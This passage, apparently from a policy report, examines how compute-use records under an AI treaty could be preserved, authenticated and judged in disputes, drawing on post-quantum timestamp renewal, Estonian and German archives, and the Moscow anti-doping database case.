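Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two separate evidence records for the same data, with different hash functions, authorities and signature algorithms. They point out that people may discover only later that an algorithm was already weak, and that one broken signature algorithm can affect many authorities at once. A second chain that began in July 2027 with SLH-DSA and SHA-3 would have survived either missed renewal, as long as someone renewed it before its own certificates expired.

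### What the archive has to keep

So that timestamps can still be checked later, Gondrom and colleagues require the archive to preserve the certificates and revocation data for each one, preferably inside the timestamp itself. In *A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems*, Dilly and Martina also propose that the archive check the original signature when a document arrives, then preserve the result and the rules it applied. Later inspectors then don't have to work out what counted as a valid signature at the time.

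| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The record and its original signature | There is nothing to check or rehash |
| Certificates up to a trusted root key | The inspector can't tell whose key signed |
| Revocation data from the time of signing | Nobody can rule out a key already reported stolen |
| Every timestamp and its inclusion proof | The chain has a gap, and the original date is lost |
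| The result of the first check, and the rules applied | A later dispute starts from the beginning |
| Dates on which experts considered each algorithm secure | The inspector can't tell whether a renewal came in time |
| Descriptions of the file formats, with sample files | The file is intact but nobody can read it |
| Verification software and its source code | Nobody can repeat the check |

The archive should have all of this material timestamped together with the record. An evidence record has a separate field for certificates and similar data, but none of the evidence record's timestamps cover that field, so a forger could alter its contents.

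Software compatibility can become a problem within a few years. When Estonia changed its signature format in 2015, computers with older versions of the national ID software could not open the new files, according to id.ee's *We give BDOC signatures as of 2015*. The government was already planning a service to check historic signatures. Besides signature software, a compute archive would need Cankaya's emulator and the settings the operator recorded at the time to repeat a calculation from 2027.

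### Archives in Estonia and Germany

Europe has standard formats that keep much of this material inside the signed file. They are CAdES for general data, XAdES for XML and PAdES for PDF. ETSI (2018) describes signatures at increasing levels of protection. The basic level contains only the signature, the next adds a trusted time, and the third adds the material for long-term checking. The highest level, called LTA, also includes archive timestamps that the file's keeper can renew.

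Dilly and Martina think these formats work best for files that support them, and that separate evidence records work best for mixed collections. An operator's declaration could therefore be a PDF with a PAdES signature, while checkpoints, meter readings and traffic hashes would need separate evidence records.

Estonia has already had to deal with a failing hash function, SHA-1. In 2002, Estonians began signing files in a format called DDOC, which relied on SHA-1. The website for the national identity card, id.ee, warned that DDOC files would lose their authenticity over time. The country's timestamping service stopped accepting SHA-1 requests in January 2016, according to id.ee's *SK time-stamping service to restrict the use of SHA-1 and SHA-224*.

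Since July 2021, Estonia's ID card software has shown a warning beside DDOC signatures unless the file received a new timestamp before 1 July 2018. According to the Information System Authority's *The new version of the ID card software will change the status* (2021), the new timestamped envelope helps reveal changes to the old one. The cutoff came more than a year after the first public SHA-1 collision, so Estonia accepted some files from a period when forgery was already possible. It also treated unrenewed signatures as valid with a warning, which would be too lenient for a dispute between rival states.

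Estonia's data-exchange software, X-Road, avoids a backlog of unstamped records. By default, it timestamps new messages in batches once a minute, according to the Nordic Institute's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*. If timestamping fails, it keeps processing messages for up to four hours. With the same limit in a compute agreement, a 20,000-chip cluster could accumulate at most 80,000 chip-hours of use without a timestamp.

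Germany needs its evidence to last much longer. A 2016 government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Aufbewahrung von Notariatsunterlagen*, mentions a retention period of 100 years for most notarial records. Notaries have stored their deeds in a central electronic archive since 2022, according to a later bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer elektronischen Präsenzbeurkundung*. Germany's information security office (BSI, not the British standards body with the same initials) also publishes guidance for authorities and businesses on preserving signed documents, the *Guideline for long-term evidence preservation of digital signatures or electronic data* (2024). These institutions show that governments take renewal seriously, but the notarial archive is too new to show whether renewal works over a century.

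### Kao's evidence records for regulated AI

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) applies similar methods to AI in hospitals, drug development and finance. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, which sells such a system and has patent applications pending. The company has not released the code, so outsiders can't repeat his measurements.

In Kao's system, each AI job produces one record of eight 32-byte hashes and a signature. The hashes cover the job's identifier, the model, the code, the input, the output, the policy in force, the hardware environment and a link to the previous record. With a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature, the record is 320 bytes, however large the job.

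Kao gives the record's usual size as 320 to 512 bytes, but this applies only to conventional signatures. His figures rise to 3.6 kilobytes with ML-DSA-65 and 8.1 kilobytes with SLH-DSA-128s. The layout also has no separate fields for chip count or job length, which an inspectorate would need for compute accounting.

He defines three security properties against an attacker with a quantum computer:

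- **Q-Audit Integrity:** the attacker can't make a valid record of a job that the system never recorded.
- **Q-Non-Equivocation:** the attacker can't make two different logs that both pass verification and end in the same hash.
- **Q-Binding:** the attacker can't make one record fit two different jobs.

Kao's proof of the first property requires both a secure signature scheme and a hash function without known collisions. The proofs of the other two properties require only the hash function, so those properties would still hold if elliptic-curve signatures were broken.

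In these definitions, the attacker can copy, delete and insert stored records but doesn't have the signing key. That fits an honest company facing dishonest outsiders better than it fits a compute agreement, where an operator under suspicion might control the whole system. Q-Non-Equivocation also doesn't rule out a split view in which the two logs end in different hashes.

For moving existing logs to post-quantum signatures, Kao proposes three methods:

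| Method | What the operator does | What others have to trust | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid signatures | Signs each new record with both an old and a post-quantum scheme | The existing system | One extra signature per record; old records gain nothing |
| Re-signing | Has a protected service sign each old record with a post-quantum key | The service, and that nobody altered the log beforehand | 10 million records take about 2,000 seconds on one processor core |
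| Merkle-root anchoring | Hashes old records in batches and signs each batch's root | Whoever builds the trees | 100 million records need 24,415 signatures, or under 5 seconds, plus the hashing |

These times assume 5,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures per second, a speed Kao took from published benchmarks. SLH-DSA-128s produces only about five per second. At that speed, one core would need about 23 days to re-sign 10 million records, but only about 81 minutes to sign the 24,415 roots. Anchoring therefore makes SLH-DSA, the more cautious scheme, practical for old logs.

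None of the three methods includes a timestamp from an outside authority, so an operator could re-sign a forged log in 2034 and write 2029 beside the signature. Dilly and Martina note that a post-quantum signature over a date does not by itself prove that the date is correct. Their design sends the Merkle root to a timestamp authority with a post-quantum key, but they stress that this can't repair evidence captured after the old algorithm has failed. Their prototype creates these timestamps locally and does not yet use an independent authority. An inspectorate could combine anchoring with two or more outside timestamps and its own copy of the roots.

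### Who should renew the evidence?

Gondrom and colleagues leave it to the archive or the data's owner to watch for weakening algorithms. That works for a hospital that wants its records to remain valid. But an AI operator whose genuine log shows a forbidden run would benefit from missing the deadline for renewing the evidence, because it could then dismiss the log as a forgery without having to destroy it.

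The inspectorate would also be unsafe as the only archive, because it might run short of money, or officials from a rival state might neglect records that would clear the operator. Both sides should therefore hold complete copies of the evidence records and be free to renew them without the other's permission. This takes little effort, since timestamp renewal needs no access to the operator's secrets and one new timestamp can cover an entire archive.

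Hash-tree renewal is harder to share because it needs the data. The operator could give the inspectorate an encrypted copy and keep the key. The inspectorate could then rehash the encrypted file as often as necessary without reading the data.

Gondrom and colleagues warn of two problems with encrypted archives. First, the evidence applies only to the exact encrypted file, so it would not cover a version re-encrypted later with a stronger method. Second, with some encryption methods, someone could produce a different key that decrypts the same file to different content. The operator should therefore hand over a commitment to the key along with the file, and use a method that allows the file to decrypt to only one content.

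Operators might accept this for logs but refuse it for model weights, since a rival state would have decades to look for a way to decrypt its copy. For weights, the agreement could let the operator keep two copies in separate buildings it controls and require the inspectorate to seal both. It would also have to make the operator open them for rehashing.

Neither side should discard old timestamps after a renewal. In some schemes, a notary checks the previous attestation and replaces it with a new one. Geihs and colleagues point out that later checkers must then trust every notary in the sequence, because they can no longer examine the earlier evidence.

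The agreement also needs fixed triggers for renewal, such as a certificate with one year left, a published attack or a government warning. The warnings of December 2026 did not name the affected algorithms, so an archive could not have told which of its timestamps were at risk. After a warning like that, the archive should renew all its timestamps under a post-quantum scheme. Each side could also pick a few old records at random every year and try to verify them using only its own archive, while people who know the old software can still help.

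## How is a disputed or incomplete record judged?

Evidence can still be disputed even when both sides have renewed it on time. A tribunal may have to decide which of two versions of a log to believe, or what a gap of several hours in a log means. Arbitrators had to decide both when they examined the database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory.

### The Moscow laboratory's database

Between 2011 and 2015, the laboratory helped hide doping by Russian athletes. If a first test looked positive, a deputy sports minister could order the staff to "save" the athlete. The staff then reported the sample as negative and falsified the result in the laboratory's database. Investigators working for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) exposed the scheme in 2016. That summer the Investigative Committee, a police agency under the Russian president, sealed the laboratory.

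In October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database covering January 2012 to August 2015. It contained suspicious results that the laboratory had never reported, and WADA wanted the original data to check them. WADA had declared Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant in 2015 and reinstated it in September 2018 on condition that WADA received the authentic data by the end of the year. WADA's technicians copied 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019, after the deadline.

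The most detailed public account of what happened to the data is the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the award of three arbitrators. These are some of their findings:

| Date | What somebody did |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Set the system's clock to November 2015 and deleted and created files; deleted at least 450 backups; overwrote free disk space with zeros; set the clock to August 2015 and reformatted a second disk; erased these commands from the logs |
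| 1–9 January 2019 | Deleted 19,982 files and folders |
| 8 January | Set the clock to May 2015 and replaced the database with an older version; deleted 632 database files |
| 16 January | Set another server's clock to August 2015, reformatted one of its disks and overwrote free space on another |

WADA's team was in the laboratory during the last of these changes. On 8 January, someone resetting the clock to the correct date mixed up the day and the month, which set it to 1 August 2019.

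The database also stored messages between staff. Compared with the whistleblower's copy, the 2019 version had three altered messages and ten new ones, and 25 were missing. In one original message, from July 2013, an employee told another that he would soon hand something over. In the 2019 version, the message was a proposal to let a colleague in on an existing scheme in which staff made samples look positive and athletes and their trainers paid them bonuses. The change supported a Russian claim that Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director who had exposed the doping scheme, had been extorting money from athletes.

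### How the arbitrators decided which version was genuine

RUSADA's forensic expert objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. WADA had withheld some of its files and custody documents to protect the source, which made the objection harder to answer.

The arbitrators therefore began with evidence from the laboratory's own disks. WADA's experts had recovered deleted fragments of the database containing traces of the three altered messages in their original form. The altered messages' identification numbers were also out of order. Where a new text was too long to fit in the old one's space, the database had split it between two places, which it had not done with any other message. The experts concluded that somebody had changed the messages between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

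The arbitrators used the whistleblower's copy only after that, to judge the other 35 messages. WADA had held the copy since 2017, and it agreed with the fragments from Moscow. When WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's expert how the older messages could have ended up among the deleted data if they were not genuine, he could not give even a theoretical explanation.

The laboratory's system administrator said in a written statement that he had moved the clock back to fix instability and deleted commands for his own convenience. But RUSADA itself had filed a technical report that found no sign of instability in the database servers. Russian experts said he had deleted the 450 backups to free up space, although about 93% of the disk was already empty. The administrator did not appear for questioning, reportedly because of pneumonia, and the arbitrators gave his statement very little weight.

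### What followed

The arbitrators held RUSADA liable even though WADA did not accuse it of changing the data and both sides agreed that it had no control over them. Under WADA's rules, government interference is no excuse, and the arbitrators thought the system would otherwise be "toothless".

WADA asked for four years of penalties, and the arbitrators imposed two. For those two years, Russia could not host the Olympics or world championships, and its flag and anthem could not appear there, though its athletes could still compete as neutrals. RUSADA also had to contribute $1.27 million to the cost of the investigation, which had taken at least 6,000 hours by September 2019. WADA (2021) complained that the award did not fully explain the lighter penalties. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on manipulation flawed and one-sided but did not challenge the award.

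The damaged data remained useful. According to LawInSport's *WADA hands over priority athlete cases to Anti-Doping Organizations in Russia investigation*, the manipulation affected the files of 145 of the 298 athletes WADA had prioritized, but WADA prepared case files for all 298. By April 2026, sports bodies had imposed 302 sanctions on 291 athletes (The Star, *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA*, 2026). In athletics, prosecutors combined the data with evidence from the 2016 investigation and retested stored urine where relevant, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026). But the arbitrators wrote that nobody would ever know how many cheats had escaped because of the deletions.

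### Why the independent copy mattered

The whistleblower's copy was valuable because it left the laboratory before anyone knew which messages would matter in 2019. The fact that it matched the deleted fragments was especially persuasive, because WADA held the copy and the Russian authorities held the disks, so neither side could have changed both.

An official seal did not protect the files at Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) quotes WADA's investigators as finding that "a vast number of files" disappeared between 21 and 25 July 2016, after Russia's Investigative Committee had taken control of the laboratory. Compute records in a vault guarded only by the operator's government would be little better protected.

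WADA was also lucky that the fragments survived. In the 2036 case, the operator might have scrapped its disks along with its chips, leaving no fragments to compare. The inspectorate should therefore obtain its own copies or hashes in 2027, with a custody history it can disclose in full. Regular hashes of the Moscow database would have quickly revealed that somebody had changed it, but only a copy could show what the original messages said.

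### How courts authenticate digital records

In the United States, a party can prove that a digital record is authentic without bringing a technician to court. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a machine's process produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that copied data matches the original, as shown by a method of digital identification, normally a comparison of hashes. Both rules took effect in December 2017.

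A compute dispute might need both certificates. An engineer could certify under 902(13) that meter 93 measures electricity accurately, and an analyst could certify under 902(14) that the inspectorate's copy of the readings has the right SHA-256 hash. The other side must receive notice and may challenge either certificate. Neither certificate would prove that all the electricity had passed through the meter.

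The rules would work less well between rival states. In a civil case, a certificate signed abroad must expose its signer to criminal punishment there if it is false. That threat does little to deter a signer whose government ordered the falsehood.

International courts generally have few rules that exclude evidence, and judges decide freely how much weight to give it. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania had known about mines that damaged two British warships in its waters. Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, so the court allowed it to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence and concluded that Albania must have known. An inspectorate could make a similar argument if all the direct evidence of a training run were inside the accused state's data centres.

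Free evaluation suits unusual evidence, such as a leaked database, but makes the result hard to predict. Standard collection methods give judges a firmer basis for assessing evidence. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020, gives guidance on using material from the internet to investigate international crimes. It advises investigators to save the web address, the page's source code, the available metadata and a hash, and to record who collected the material and when. They should then examine the source, the file and its content separately. The protocol would suit public evidence about a data centre, such as a worker's photographs or a job advertisement, but it was not written for chip logs and does not bind courts.

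### The danger of presuming that a computer is right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1999 to 2015, they reportedly convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from the Post Office's faulty Horizon software. Mayer Brown (2025) reports only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The rise from about eight a year to more than 50 should have raised doubts about the software.

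Until 2000, anyone who used computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains that after Parliament repealed that rule, defendants had to find evidence of a fault. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of the information about faults in the Horizon system. In May 2024, Parliament passed a special law quashing the Horizon convictions.

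A compute tribunal could err by presuming that either side's device was right. A guilty operator could use its own log to escape blame if the tribunal presumed that the operator's log server was reliable. If the tribunal presumed the same of the inspectorate's meter, an honest operator would have to find a fault in a sealed device that it was not allowed to open. The party that relies on a device should therefore have to disclose the device's error reports, software changes and test results, and let the other side's experts examine an identical one.

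Reform in England and Wales has been slow. The government asked for views in January 2025 through *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It acknowledged in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limits. It also warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow trials. In September 2026, the government's website still listed the request for views only as a closed call for evidence.

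The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* proposes a compromise that would keep the burden of proof on the prosecution but set different levels of scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, partly automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Under a compute agreement, software that classifies whether network traffic looks like training would need the most scrutiny, and a certified electricity meter would need the least.

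### "Our key was stolen"

Suppose that in 2036 the inspectorate produces a log from July 2027, signed with chip 204417's key, that shows the chip taking part in the forbidden run. The accused state replies that somebody stole the key and forged the log.

The state's own archive can defeat its claim that the log was forged, but can hardly prove it. If the archive contains the same log, the state has to explain how the forger got into the archive too. A different log proves little, because the state may have rewritten its copy, as somebody did in Moscow. An honest state needs something that the other side signed at the time, such as a receipt from the inspectorate with a log head that does not match the alleged log.

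If the inspectorate's copy arrived in 2027, it rules out a theft in 2030, but only for a tribunal that trusts the inspectorate's date. A state that accuses the inspectorate of forgery will not accept the inspectorate's own notes. It will have more trouble disputing a paper receipt that its representative signed in 2027, or a log head that an independent witness saved that month. Somebody still has to produce the log that matches the log head.

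None of these holdings can rule out a theft before July 2027. The tribunal would then have to consider how much one stolen key could explain. The forbidden run needed the equivalent of about 8,000 chips working all year, so thousands of other chips should have matching logs. A thief with a single key could not have forged those logs or raised the electricity readings. If the state received a daily receipt for everything filed in its name, it would also have to explain why it had not objected to the forged log in 2027.

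### "That algorithm was broken by then"

If the signature algorithm is broken, someone could have forged all 8,000 logs, as well as the signed meter readings and the witnesses' countersignatures if they used the same algorithm. More signatures made with that algorithm would therefore add nothing to the inspectorate's case.

It would need evidence that does not depend on the algorithm, such as a paper receipt, a log head that a witness stored in its own archive, network hashes that both sides saved as they arrived, or a timestamp renewed before the break. The table shows which evidence from July 2027 would defeat each defence.

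| Evidence | Key stolen after July 2027 | Algorithm broken after July 2027 | Theft or secret break before the log was filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own copy of the same log | Yes, unless an intruder planted it | Yes, unless an intruder planted it | Usually not; the state may have stored a forgery unknowingly |
| A different log in the state's archive | No | No | No |
| The inspectorate's copy and its own note of the date | Only if the tribunal trusts the inspectorate | Only if the tribunal trusts the inspectorate | No |
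| The inspectorate's copy and the state's paper receipt | Yes | Yes | No |
| The log and a matching log head saved by a witness | Yes | Yes | No |
| The log and a witness's countersignature in the same algorithm, with no saved copy | Yes | No | No |

The state should also have to say when the algorithm was broken. If researchers published the attack in 2033, it casts no doubt on a log that a witness can date to 2027. The state may instead claim that somebody already had a secret method in 2027. The announcements of December 2026 make this claim more believable for some elliptic-curve signatures. A cautious tribunal would give such a signature little weight by itself and ask who delivered the log, who received it and whether it matches the electricity readings.

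An innocent state could also raise both defences. If an intelligence agency stole its keys and planted false logs, the state might be unable to prove it. A tribunal should therefore not convict on chip signatures alone, even when they are valid and clearly dated.

### What should a missing record count for?

The March 2027 log has a gap of 3 hours and 45 minutes, which the operator blames on a disk failure. The agreement could provide for the gap in four ways.

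The strictest approach is exclusion, in which the tribunal ignores any record with a serious custody flaw. This gives inspectors a strong reason to follow procedure and protects an accused state from evidence that a rival may have altered. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça has excluded evidence that came without hashes. But if the rule also covered flaws on the operator's side, an operator could get rid of an incriminating log by damaging it. The tribunal could also end up ignoring a genuine log that would have cleared an honest operator. The International Criminal Court has a narrower rule for evidence obtained in breach of its statute or of human rights. It excludes such evidence only if the breach casts substantial doubt on its reliability or if using it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings.

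Giving the record less weight is more flexible. The tribunal still reads the rest of the March log, but how much less it trusts the log depends on how easily somebody could have changed it and what other records show. This is the fairest response to most accidents, and the OPCW weighs gaps in much the same way when it compares custody forms with videos and interviews. Its weakness is that a guilty operator may suffer little for losing a record, since a missing log only arouses suspicion when the log itself would have proved a violation.

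An adverse inference removes that advantage, because the tribunal assumes that the missing record would have hurt the party that lost it. But records are often lost by accident. Suppose one operator in 100 is cheating, and such gaps occur at half of the cheating sites but only 5% of the honest ones. After a gap, the chance that the operator is cheating is still only about 9%. In US federal civil cases, judges may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive the other side of it. This rule protects honest operators, but intent is hard to prove when the suspect also controls the server's command logs.

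Secrecy can also be a legitimate reason to withhold records. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to produce naval orders on security grounds, and the court declined to draw conclusions from the refusal. AI developers would make the same argument about model weights. A tribunal could be more willing to accept it if the operator offered to have the weights checked in a closed environment.

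In a compute case, calculating what could have run during a gap in the records can at least limit what a tribunal infers from it. The March gap was far too short to contain the forbidden run, so the tribunal could not establish the violation from those hours alone, even if it assumed the worst about them.

The last option is to treat failure to keep the records as a breach in itself, as in the RUSADA case. WADA had to show only that the data it received were not authentic. It did not have to show which athletes the deletions had protected or who had typed the commands. This approach is the best response to a state that destroys its records and then demands proof of what was in them. It also gives the state a reason to protect the records from its own officials.

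But such a rule also punishes honest operators for bad luck. If an honest site has a 5% chance each year of losing more than an hour of its log, it has a 37% chance of doing so at least once in nine years. If it keeps a second copy that fails independently at the same rate, the chance that both copies suffer such a loss in the same year is only about 2% over the nine years, and the two losses would rarely cover the same hour. The agreement can therefore require two copies and allow small gaps. It should also penalize operators much less for losses they report within a day than for losses inspectors discover.

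The fairest rule depends largely on who held the record when it was lost or damaged. If the inspectorate broke the chain of custody, the tribunal should give the record less weight or exclude it, and should not penalize the operator. If the operator lost the record by accident and reported it promptly, the tribunal should treat the loss as a minor breach with a small penalty. It should draw an adverse inference only if there is further evidence, such as a reset clock, erased commands or a pattern of gaps at times when the electricity meter shows heavy use.
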